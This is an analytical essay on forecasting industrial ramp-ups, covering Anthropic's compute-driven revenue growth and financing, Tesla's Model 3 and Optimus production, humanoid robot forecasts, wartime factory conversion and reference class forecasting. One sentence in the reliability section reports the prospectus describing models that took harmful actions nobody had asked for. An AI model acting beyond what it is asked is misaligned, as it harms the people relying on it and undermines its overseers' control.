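The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, while its revenue rose 14-fold. Anthropic was therefore able to sell far more than it had planned for by spending about 3.8 times as much on computing and earning about 3.7 times as much revenue from each dollar spent.

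The second factor is as large as the first. In early 2025 Anthropic was spending twice its revenue on computing, which suggests that much of that computing was used to develop models and that managers could shift some of it to serving customers. More efficient software and higher prices may also have contributed, but the published totals do not separate their effects.

By the third quarter this slack seems to have run out. Anthropic's computing costs rose to nearly $10 billion that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and each dollar spent on computing brought in slightly less revenue than in the first half. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the $567 million loss to $5 billion of capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice, which would be about half of its computing costs for the quarter. Anthropic had made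 an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, so the first visible effect of running out of slack was a fall in its profit margin.

Usage limits are harder to interpret. In July 2025, well before the fastest growth, Anthropic announced weekly limits for paying subscribers and said that some were running its coding tool around the clock. Such limits ration computing power, but a company might impose them even with capacity to spare, because a subscriber on a flat fee can cost more than they pay. The prospectus warns that Anthropic may be unable to serve its customers adequately if it cannot get enough computing power, but this does not show that Anthropic was turning customers away.

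The evidence on reliability is also mixed. Anthropic blamed a period of worse answers in August and September 2025 on three infrastructure bugs, and denied that it ever lowered quality because of demand. In August 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Growth may have left too few people on that work, but the prospectus also describes models that took harmful actions nobody had asked for, and a model whose training the company delayed over security concerns. Whether the reason was growth or caution, those engineers stopped building products, and the revenue figures do not show that loss.

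### Does renting move the limit to suppliers?

Data centres and chips take so long to build that a company building its own could not have tripled in a quarter. Anthropic could use capacity that others had already started to build, sometimes for their own use. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, describes a contract worth $1.25 billion a month with Musk's xAI, a direct competitor. The prospectus also lists large contracts with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and several smaller providers.

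Renting computing power lets one company grow faster than the industry, but only by taking a larger share of the industry's supply. Epoch AI expects the leading developers' growth to become tied to total chip production once their share is much larger. If a developer started with a tenth of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled it every year while the world's total grew 2.25-fold a year, it would hold half of the total in less than three years. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so the two cannot both keep growing this fast for long unless chip production speeds up.

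Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion, almost all on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Continuing the fourfold trend through that year would cost roughly $100 billion, so these commitments cover about 70% of what Anthropic would need. It would have to find the rest at short notice again or grow more slowly. The comparison is rough because payments due in a year need not match the costs a company reports for it.

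Anthropic could expand without waiting to build because it rented computing capacity. Renting explains only about half of its growth in the first half of 2026, and the other half came from earning more on each dollar it spent on computing.

### Will lenders keep paying?

Suppliers build only if someone pays them in advance, so the main limit on expansion could shift again, from chips to credit. Epoch's financing study tested whether credit was a limit for Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Anthropic's revenue run rate was then under $9 billion. Epoch traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the plan, much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

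The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than one gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which benefits from the sale of these systems, promises to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Broadcom's promise lowered the rate by at most 2.75 points, because the guaranteed lenders also get repaid first, which reduces their risk.

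Another $15.2 billion is financing five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts for computing. The company Fluidstack will rent them and supply their computing capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to absorb part of the loss if Fluidstack defaults.

Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the evidence supports this in the short run. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. In November 2026 it was seeking tens of billions more from the public and from suppliers such as Nvidia and Broadcom. A company with that much cash pays for short-term capacity because it cannot get long-term capacity soon enough.

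The study is weaker evidence for later years. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost between $600 billion and $700 billion, and similar guarantees would expose Broadcom to losses of more than $500 billion. Lenders who accepted the first guarantee may not accept guarantees on that scale.

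The largest buyers are also running out of their own money. Epoch calculated in June that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) had already expected companies to turn to debt, much of it from private lenders. The Information called capital the main bottleneck, but in introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three rental companies that depend on cheap credit to expand.

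If lenders pull back, they will probably pull back from all AI companies at once, after one of them disappoints. Anthropic's suppliers are also its guarantors and investors, so a fall in its revenue would reduce their sales and weaken their guarantees at the same time. A forecast of steady growth should allow for this possibility.

### Do AI tools replace scarce staff?

Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives Anthropic's revenue per employee over the latest twelve months as $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. Dividing revenue by these figures suggests that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees if the twelve months ended in September 2026, up from about 1,900 a year earlier. If they ended in June, it had about 3,000, up from about 1,000. In both cases the workforce nearly tripled while revenue grew about 13-fold.

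In May 2026, Epoch estimated far higher revenue per employee, at $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, probably because it divided a run rate by the number of staff. Both figures were higher than those of every other technology company in the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies.

Anthropic credits its own tools for part of this. It says that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean more useful work, particularly when a program writes it. The company also tripled its workforce, which it would have had little reason to do if the tools had simply replaced scarce staff.

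Other causes could have raised revenue per employee without any change in how people work. Extra use of an existing model requires computing power but hardly any additional staff. According to the prospectus, customers Anthropic already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, and this growth did not require winning new customers. Anthropic also rents data centres, so many of the people who build and run them work for other companies.

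Access to advanced coding tools cannot be the main reason for Anthropic's high revenue per employee. OpenAI has such tools too, yet its revenue per employee was less than half of Anthropic's. Anthropic also sells its tools to other software companies, and none of the large listed ones matched its figure. However, Anthropic's own engineers may use the tools earlier and better than its customers do.

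Anthropic's hiring is a more surprising departure from the record. Nearly tripling its staff in a year means at least 17 newcomers for every ten people already there, compared with about six for every ten experienced officers at ICE in January 2026. By the Penrose effect, Anthropic should struggle to absorb them. AI tools might help by answering newcomers' questions and doing routine work that would otherwise take up their colleagues' time, but nobody has published a measurement of this. Any strain would be slow to affect revenue, since sales in 2026 depended largely on models and customer relationships that a much smaller staff had built.

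## Robots and the forecasts of very fast industrial growth

Anthropic could rent computing power that other companies had already started to build, but a company that wants to make a million robots a year has to go through the whole ramp-up itself, because there are no spare robot factories to rent. Yet some forecasters expect advanced AI to multiply the world's robot output many times over within a few years. Tesla's history offers a comparison, because the company is now trying to mass-produce a humanoid robot in the Californian factory where it once struggled to build enough cars.

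### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla started building the Model 3, a cheaper car than its earlier ones, in July 2017. That month Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would be making 5,000 a week by December, according to Spiria's *Over 5,000 Model 3s built in a week* (2018). Fortune (2018) reported that Musk had projected about 1,600 cars for the third quarter and that Tesla built 260.

The other promised figures in the table are calculated by assuming that output would have risen in a straight line from about 350 cars a week at the end of September to 5,000 at the end of December, and then stayed there. The totals built are Tesla's own figures, and Deepwater's *Thoughts on Tesla’s Q2 Production and Delivery Numbers* lists those for 2018.

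| Quarter | Promised | Built | Built per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2017 | about 1,600 | 260 | 20 |
| Fourth, 2017 | about 35,000 | 2,425 | 190 |
| First, 2018 | 65,000 | 9,766 | 750 |
| Second, 2018 | 65,000 | 28,578 | 2,200 |

Tesla reached the promised rate six months late, building 5,031 cars in the last week of June 2018, according to a company statement carried by The Auto Channel (2018). By then it had built about 41,000 Model 3s, a quarter of the 167,000 that Musk's schedule implied.

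Tesla also could not yet sustain that pace. It averaged about 4,100 Model 3s a week in the next quarter, and did not average 5,000 over a whole quarter until spring 2019. Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2018 2Q* (2018) converted the record week's output of all models, about 7,000 vehicles, to an annual rate of 350,000. The following quarter's output was equivalent to about 320,000 a year.

The first bottleneck was in Nevada, where Tesla packed battery cells into modules, with four modules to a car. In November 2017 Musk said that a contractor's work on one of the automated line's four zones had failed and that Tesla was redoing it, including the software. Until the machines worked, employees assembled some modules by hand.

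At the car plant, Tesla had given machines some jobs that people find easy, and Musk admitted in early 2018 that it had relied too much on automation. By his account, one robot kept failing to pick up fibreglass mats that went on top of the battery, and engineers spent a long time trying to fix it before finding that the car didn't need the mats. Tesla hired more workers and put up another assembly line in a tent outside the factory. The Drive reported that the tent produced 20% of the Model 3s in the record week.

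Most of the delay therefore arose because engineers had designed the production process badly and then had to debug it. Better planning might have avoided much of this delay, which is one reason to think AI could speed up a ramp-up.

### Optimus and its Chinese rivals

Tesla planned to make 5,000 of its Optimus humanoid robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. China Daily's *Optimized, primed — next-Gen robots start rollout* reported that Tesla also aimed to have the capacity to make 100,000 a month by 2027. The consultancy Omdia listed Tesla among several companies that each shipped 150–500 robots in 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026).

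Tesla announced in October 2026 that it had made its first production-quality robots, but it did not say how many (Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026)). Such a late start makes 50,000 for the year very unlikely. Musk now wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 (ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026)). That is about a million a year, compared with 1.2 million under the older target. Tesla has missed its near-term targets by a wide margin while hardly changing the distant one, so each new plan requires faster growth than the last.

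Some of the work has gone quickly. Tesla cleared an old car line in 46 days, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, and announced the first production-quality robots less than six months after the last cars left the line. Most of the equipment needed to make a million robots a year is already in the building. Money doesn't seem to be the limit either, since Tesla expected to invest more than $25 billion across all its projects in 2026, up from about $8.5 billion in 2025.

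Engineers still have to debug about 10,000 Optimus components and production details, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), and restrictions on rare-earth magnets from China limit supply. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, also gives durability and AI as reasons for the delay in deliveries. Tesla will keep 10,000–20,000 robots to practise tasks and generate training data, so it could make a fair number before any customer receives one. It is also building a factory in Texas for 10 million robots a year, though iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* notes that this is planned capacity.

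Musk's new target of 20,000 Optimus robots a week isn't absurd, judging by the Model 3 alone. After building the first Model 3s, Tesla took twelve months to reach its target of 5,000 in a week and about 21 months to begin a quarter that averaged that rate. On the same schedule, Optimus would have its first week of 20,000 in October 2027 and its first full quarter at that rate in the second half of 2028. But Optimus is probably harder, because the target is four times as high, the robot's hands are unfinished, and Tesla says no supply chain for humanoid robots existed.

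Chinese companies make most of the humanoid robots that customers have actually received. Estimates of how many vary widely.

| Period and source of the count | All makers counted | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Omdia | about 13,000 | over 5,100 | 4,200 |
| First half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| First half of 2026, Counterpoint | over 22,000 | about 9,700 | over 7,000 |
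| First half of 2026, Chinese industry alliance | over 30,000 (China only) | – | – |
| First half of 2026, Chinese industry committee | over 40,000 (China only) | – | – |

The 2026 figures come, in order, from WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Different definitions of "humanoid" may explain part of the gap. AgiBot also sells robots with a human-shaped torso on wheels, which Unitree refuses to call humanoid, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

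Shipments grew almost fourfold in a year by both international counts, but few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint found that 34% went to entertainment, 27% to research and data collection, and only 13% to manufacturing. Smart Analytics Global put over 70% in "industrial and commercial" uses, a category that may include guides and performers. Demand for robots that entertain people is weak evidence of demand for robots that can replace workers.

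Conventional forecasts still predict rapid growth. Bank of America expects 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030 (Fortune, 2026), which implies growth of roughly 90% a year. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 and 500,000 for the same years, or roughly 70% a year.

### Forecasts of much faster growth

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, while human managers and engineers still ran the factories. They estimate that 16,000 humanoids were made in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months, a pace they don't expect to last. In their example, output reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when demand jumps. They think 1.5–3 million a year would then be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible.

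In AI 2027, the United States and China set up special economic zones during 2028, where governments waive regulations and a superintelligent AI plans production. The AI instructs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The workers first convert existing factories to make robots, then use the robots to build better factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and trade with the rest of the economy makes it grow faster.

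*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robots and factories together can reproduce themselves about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some organisms do.

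Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from about 10,000 humanoids a year and the weight of the world's cars. Factories make about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each. If they could switch to robots weighing 80 kilograms at half the efficiency, they would make

$$\frac{90 \text{ million} \times 1{,}500 \times 0.5}{80} \approx 840 \text{ million}$$

robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it might take less than five years. Without the car factories, output would need 17 years of doubling to get there. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2–10 times faster than past ones.

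| Forecast | Starting point | Later output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 90,000 in 2026 | 1.2 million in 2030 | 1.9-fold a year |
| Denain and Rivière | 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 | 1.5–10 million a year at the end of 2030 | 2- to 3.7-fold a year |
| AI 2027 | Existing factories in 2028 | 12 million a year at the end of 2028 | Economy doubles in a year or less |
| Forethought | Present physical output | Ten times as much in a few years | Later doubles about yearly |
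| Todd | 10,000 a year | 1 billion a year within five years | Tenfold a year |

A rise from 200,000 to 12 million humanoids would be a sixtyfold increase in one year. But AI 2027 counts robots of various kinds, and the world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners. How surprising a million robots a month would be depends on what the robots can do.

Todd's estimate has a clearer weakness, since a car factory's output by weight is a poor guide to its ability to make robot joints. Denain and Rivière count six planetary reducers in a typical humanoid. These gearboxes let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Building a billion robots a year would require six billion reducers, about 2,000 times present world output. A reader objected similarly to Todd, arguing that factories usually stop for lack of parts, that companies still build comparably precise machines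 by hand, and that the expansion would take 20 years.

A sceptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects it to take 10–20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Even that would be fast, since raising output from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in that time would mean multiplying it by 1.8 to 3.2 every year.

### Willow Run

Forecasters who expect a quick conversion often cite the Second World War. TBPN Digest (2025) summarises the analogy behind AI 2027 as a rise from zero to one bomber an hour in three years. This matches the record of Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which made B-24 bombers.

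| Step | Date | Months since the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, sketches the plant | January 1941 | 0 |
| Construction starts | April 1941 | 3 |
| First complete bomber | September 1942 | 20 |
| About one bomber per working hour | Spring 1944 | about 39 |

Ford had made only 56 bombers by the end of 1942, and critics called its Willow Run plant "Willit Run". Many workers left, partly because there was too little housing nearby. Ford had also bought hard steel dies, which suited long runs of identical parts but were slow to alter each time the Army changed the aircraft.

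Willow Run is a poor example of factory conversion because Ford built the plant on farmland. Ford's task was also easier in one respect than making a new kind of robot, because another company had already designed, tested and produced the bomber. Even so, going from the first aircraft to the full production rate took about as long as planning and building the plant.

AI 2027 assumes that factory conversion would go about five times faster than in World War II, but describes this as a very uncertain guess. At that speed, Willow Run would have gone from the first sketch to full output in about eight months. Tesla's Shanghai factory took eight months just to get from groundbreaking to its first trial cars, according to Denain and Rivière, and Ford took 8–10 months to convert an existing plant in Louisville to electric vehicles. The AI would have to plan, equip and debug the factory and reach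 full output in the time that human managers needed for part of the job.

In a reply to Todd on *How quickly could robots scale up*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, guessed that output of combat aircraft in the Second World War had grown tenfold in a year or two before slowing to a doubling every year. He inferred that a similar effort could increase humanoid robot output about tenfold a year. Denain and Rivière put wartime growth in American fighter output at 2.8-fold a year, so a tenfold increase would take more than two years. Tank output grew 4.5-fold a year and synthetic rubber output 4.7-fold, but total American munitions output less than doubled between 1942 and 1943.

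Denain and Rivière estimate that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4–2.2 in the most comparable cases. Their range would be wider if it included rubber, where the factor rose more than fourfold, or small drones since the invasion of Ukraine, where it rose by about a fifth.

### Robots that build robots

The wartime plants needed human workers, and governments could not manufacture those. If robots could do all the work in factories, mines and construction, each new robot could help make more robots and factories. The rate of growth would then depend on how long the robots and factories take to produce an equal number of new ones.

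AI 2027 illustrates how quickly a factory could copy itself by comparing its weight with the weight of its output. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, and the factory itself probably weighs well under a million tons. If it could make factories as easily as cars, it would build a copy of itself in less than a year. The comparison leaves out the steelworks, mines and power stations that supply the factory, and a ton of precision machinery is much harder to make than a ton of cars.

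Damon Binder's method, set out in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, takes suppliers into account. It uses American data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others, how much equipment each needs and how fast that equipment wears out. Binder then assumes that labour is free and finds the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested all its output. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) puts that rate at about one doubling a year.

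A one-product economy shows how much depends on reinvestment. Suppose that $100 of equipment makes $80 of new equipment a year, after paying for materials, while $10 of the old equipment wears out. With continuous reinvestment, the stock grows at a rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in

$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.8 - 0.1} \approx 1.0 \text{ year}.$$

If consumers always take half the output, the rate falls to $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$, and doubling takes 2.3 years. Consumers could instead keep taking a fixed amount, which would become a smaller share as output grew. The United States also makes too little machinery and metal to switch to maximum growth immediately. A post about Moorhouse (2026)'s interview with Binder fairly objects that the calculation shows such an explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

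A single scarce part can slow the whole process. Suppose robot factories can assemble 100,000 robots in the first year and double their capacity every year. The supply of rare-earth magnets is enough for 400,000 robots in the first year but grows by only 25% a year. In the last row, engineers halve the magnets needed per robot from the start.

| Thousands of robots a year | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
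|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly capacity | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Magnets are enough for | 400 | 500 | 625 | 781 | 977 | 1,221 |
| Robots made | 100 | 200 | 400 | 781 | 977 | 1,221 |
| Robots made with half the magnets each | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,441 |

For almost three years, a forecaster would see output double every year with no sign of a limit. Growth then drops to 25% a year, so output takes about three years to double. Halving the magnets per robot postpones the slowdown by about a year and a half. After that, growth is again 25% a year unless the supply of magnets grows faster or engineers find a substitute.

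Jones and Tonetti call such inputs "weak links". Their point also holds when producers can replace one input with another to some extent. If output is

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/x + 1/y},$$

one unit each of $x$ and $y$ gives an output of 1. With $y$ still at 1, even an unlimited amount of $x$ raises output only to 2. In the same way, free robot labour might leave output limited by magnets, energy or land.

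Denain and Rivière find that reducers are the robot part closest to becoming a bottleneck. Current world supply could equip about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used reducers. Tesla's million robots would need twice that supply with the standard number of reducers per robot, and could need more because each Optimus hand has roughly 50 actuators, the devices that move its joints. But reducers don't require a clean room, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a demand shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Simple grippers with better software could also replace complicated hands in many jobs.

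### Organisational and physical delays

Forecasters disagree mainly about how much of a ramp-up AI could shorten. Some delays are organisational, such as planning, training managers, getting permits and working out why a machine keeps stopping. Others are physical, such as casting and machining parts, opening a mine or testing whether a robot's joint lasts for years. Suppose that a share $o$ of the total time is organisational and that AI makes this part $f$ times faster. If the steps follow one another, the whole ramp-up becomes

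$$\frac{1}{o/f + (1-o)}$$

times faster. Even if the organisational part took no time at all, a fivefold gain would require $o$ to be at least 80%.

Tesla's Shanghai factory suggests that much of the construction time in the West is avoidable. Equivalent factories outside China typically take two years or more to build, so at least two-thirds of that time cannot be physically necessary. Eliminating it would make Western construction about three times faster, but would only match the speed Chinese builders already achieve without superintelligence.

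AI could shorten physical delays too, by designing robots that need fewer scarce parts or by scheduling more work in parallel. Robots could also work through the night. But Tesla's supply of Chinese magnets depends partly on Beijing's export policy, which a better factory plan would not change. The staff time that AI tools save at software companies is evidence only about organisational delays.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as the time needed to build factories. Even if superintelligent AI arrived early, a lack of machine tools could still slow industrial growth.

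The fastest construction times would be more informative than the average. If AI shortens only organisational delays, Western factories should approach the 6–9 months that Denain and Rivière consider possible in China, while the fastest Chinese time should hardly change. If AI also shortens physical lead times, the fastest Chinese time should fall well below six months, and suppliers of reducers and machine tools should deliver sooner even while orders are rising. At Fremont, it would help to know how many weeks the Optimus line spends waiting for parts and how many it spends on debugging.

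## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Tesla's promises for its robots resemble those many other organisations have made about their output. The table compares the nine cases, with two rows each for munitions and energy.

| Case | Who forecast | Promised or projected | What happened | Error | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft, 1942 | President Roosevelt | 60,000 in the year | About 48,000 | Too high | Materials, machine tools and new factories |
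| Artillery shells | US Army | 100,000 a month by October 2025 | 36,000 in March 2026 | Too high | Metal parts |
| Soviet missiles | US intelligence agencies | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 | 10–25, probably fewer | Too high | Launch sites, and a decision to wait for a smaller rocket |
| Immigration officers | US government | 10,000 new officers by January 2026 | About 5,000 | Too high | Vetting and training |
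| Solar panels | IEA | 74 GW a year from 2017 | About 280 GW a year to 2025 | Too low | Policy and falling prices |
| Nuclear reactors | Builders of 180 reactors | Their own schedules | 64% longer on average | Too fast | Custom construction and experienced crews |
| AI data centres | DataOne, for Nebius | 100 MW by December 2025 | 25 MW | Too high | Electrical and cooling systems |
| AI chips | AI 2027's compute forecast | 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 | About 40 million running, on current estimates | About right | Packaging and memory |
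| Huawei | US Commerce Department | 200,000 AI chips in 2025 | About 800,000 | Too low | High-bandwidth memory |
| Anthropic | Its own managers | Tenfold growth a year | An eightyfold yearly pace in early 2026 | Too low | Computing power |
| Humanoid robots | Tesla | 5,000 in 2025 | 150–500 | Too high | Unfinished design and debugging |

In six of the seven rows where an organisation or its government forecast its own results, the forecast was too optimistic. These cases are instructive rather than typical, and ramp-ups that go to plan attract little attention, so six in seven is not a base rate.

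Anthropic is the exception, probably because its managers were deciding how much computing power to pay for. Planning for too much capacity would have cost them money, while a company can announce 5,000 robots without spending anything. Anthropic's plan may turn out about right over the whole year, since its revenue run rate rose about 7.5-fold between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

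Outsiders overestimated capacity in some cases and underestimated it in others, often because they counted the wrong input. For example, they counted missile factories rather than launch sites, or Chinese-made parts but not Huawei's stocks of foreign ones. Press reports on missiles and data centres added further errors, so it helps to find the original estimate before judging it.

### Differences that change a forecast

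Making small, repeated units speeds up expansion most when the factory is also a copy of an earlier one. Solar manufacturers could keep building plants much like those they already had. Shells and cars are repeated units too, but the Army and Tesla first had to get a new kind of production line working, which is itself a large custom project. A forecaster should ask what a firm or state has to build before it can start producing the units in volume.

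Spare capacity can produce a sudden jump if it suits the job. Car factories in 1942, the data centres Anthropic rented and the police officers ICE hired all suited the job, but the old shell-making machinery in Texas did not.

Some lead times are set by rules, so it matters who can change those rules. ICE's managers could shorten their own training course, but Oracle had no control over the review of its pipeline.

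Experience helps builders that are repeating earlier work, as TSMC did in Arizona, but newcomers such as DataOne have less of it. Experience with a similar product helps less, since Tesla had made cars for years and still struggled with the Model 3.

### Does correcting for past errors work?

Most of the evidence on the outside view comes from public construction. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg used 70 years of transport cost data to explain reference class forecasting, which turns the outside view into a budgeting method. The planner uses past overruns to work out how much to add to a new estimate for the desired chance of staying within budget. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues report that, based on Flyvbjerg's data, rail planners would need to add 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 68% to cut the risk of an overrun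 to one in ten.

The same database, since enlarged, also covers delays. The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* gives these figures for projects around the world, measured from the decision to build.

| Project type | Projects | Late | Median delay | Delay that 80% of projects stayed within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 6 in 10 | 20% | 61% |
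| Roads | 340 | 7 in 10 | 11% | 57% |
| Buildings | 112 | 6 in 10 | 5% | 68% |
| IT | 1,318 | 5 in 10 | 0% | 58% |

The typical building opened almost on time, but one in five took at least two-thirds longer than planned. A forecaster who corrects only for the typical delay will miss most of the risk.

The British Treasury made such corrections compulsory for large projects in 2003, after the consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 of them. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* tells planners to start by adding up to 24% to the cost of an ordinary building and up to 4% to its construction time. For equipment and software development, the figures are up to 200% and 54%. These figures, which the guidance calls upper bounds, are the average overruns found at an early planning stage, so many projects will exceed them. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* still requires a correction, preferably based on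 the organisation's own past errors.

The best-known test is *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park 2021). The average overrun fell from 38% in the 50 earlier British projects to 5% in 39 transport projects approved after 2003. Of the later projects, 62% stayed within budget, against a target of 50%. Park also examined 68 American projects whose planners had used computer simulations of risk instead. Only 53% of those stayed within budget, against a target of 70%.

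The fall from 38% to 5% probably overstates the benefit. Thirty-five of the 39 later projects were roads, which tend to overrun less than most other kinds of project. Park counted only cost increases after full design and left out cancelled projects. When Park compared British and American roads alone, the difference was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The average overrun on privately financed British projects rose from 1% to 9% after the change, though there were only 11 such projects before it and eight after.

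A larger budget also makes overruns smaller because they are measured against the budget. If planners had added 38% to every earlier estimate, the average overrun would have been close to zero, even if they were no better at predicting which projects would go wrong. Reference class forecasting can correct the average, but a single project can still end up far from its estimate. The later results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over.

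Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found generally favourable results, with important exceptions. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, the method gave the most accurate forecasts before the design stage, but statistical models did better once detailed designs existed. A study of 57 hydropower projects found that the correction would have stopped some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones. A long study of one large Danish project found no improvement, because the people making the correction had interests of their own.

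People can also game the correction. Suppose an honest estimate is £100 million and the standard addition is 40%, giving £140 million. A sponsor who expects the addition can submit £80 million, which is corrected to only £112 million. Flyvbjerg doubted that the method would help much where politics was the main cause of low estimates. Daniel Kahneman told Park that it could still work if an independent body checked the estimates. Park's results fit Kahneman's view, but they do not show how many of the original estimates were deliberately low.

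A badly chosen reference class can do as much harm. One study in the review found that the method outperformed others only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. One extreme project is also weak evidence for raising every allowance, though an article on the LSE's website argues that Britain's allowances are too small because the cost of the HS2 railway exceeded even the corrected upper limits. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, suspected that the 200% allowance for IT was too large, since newer data pointed to 69%. They broadly supported the department's update but could not reproduce it because the data were confidential. They also asked for a comparison of forecasts made since 2004 with actual costs, which would be a better test than collecting more overruns.

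All this evidence is about the cost and duration of projects, mostly in construction and IT. Using it to forecast a factory's output is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one for the part of a ramp-up that consists of building and installing things.

### A procedure for forecasting a ramp-up

1. Define the quantity and the date. Output over a whole month is a better measure than a record week.
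2. Sort the promised capacity into what is operating, what is under construction and what has only been announced.
3. Find the longest chain of lead times and compare it with the deadline.
4. Choose two or more reference classes before looking up their results.
5. Adjust only for reasons you can name, and give each adjustment a size.
6. State a range and the probability of reaching the target.
7. List the events that would change the forecast, with dates.

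HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) illustrates the fifth step with a £100 million project that starts with a correction of £66 million. Planners then identify a risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. The correction falls to £36 million and the project's own cost rises to £110 million, so the total drops from £166 million to £146 million. A manager's general confidence would not justify any reduction in the correction.

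### An invented firm that promises tenfold growth

A hypothetical firm makes 10,000 pumps a month and promises to reach 100,000 a month in 18 months. The forecaster defines this target as 100,000 saleable pumps made over the whole of month 18, and sorts the capacity by stage.

| Source of output | Pumps a month | Stage | Full output, by the firm's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing line with a second shift | 15,000 | Operating | Month 4 |
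| Plant B, a copy of that line | 35,000 | Building finished, machines ordered | Month 13 |
| Plant C, with a new type of machine | 50,000 | Announced, no permit | Month 18 |

Half of the promised output depends on Plant C, which the firm has not started building. The firm allows two months for the permit, eight for the building, three for installing machines and five for reaching full output. These add up to 18 months and leave no slack. The machines take nine months to arrive and are needed by month 10, so the firm must order them within a month. It also has contracts for only 60,000 motors a month, and a supplier for the other 40,000 has not yet passed testing.

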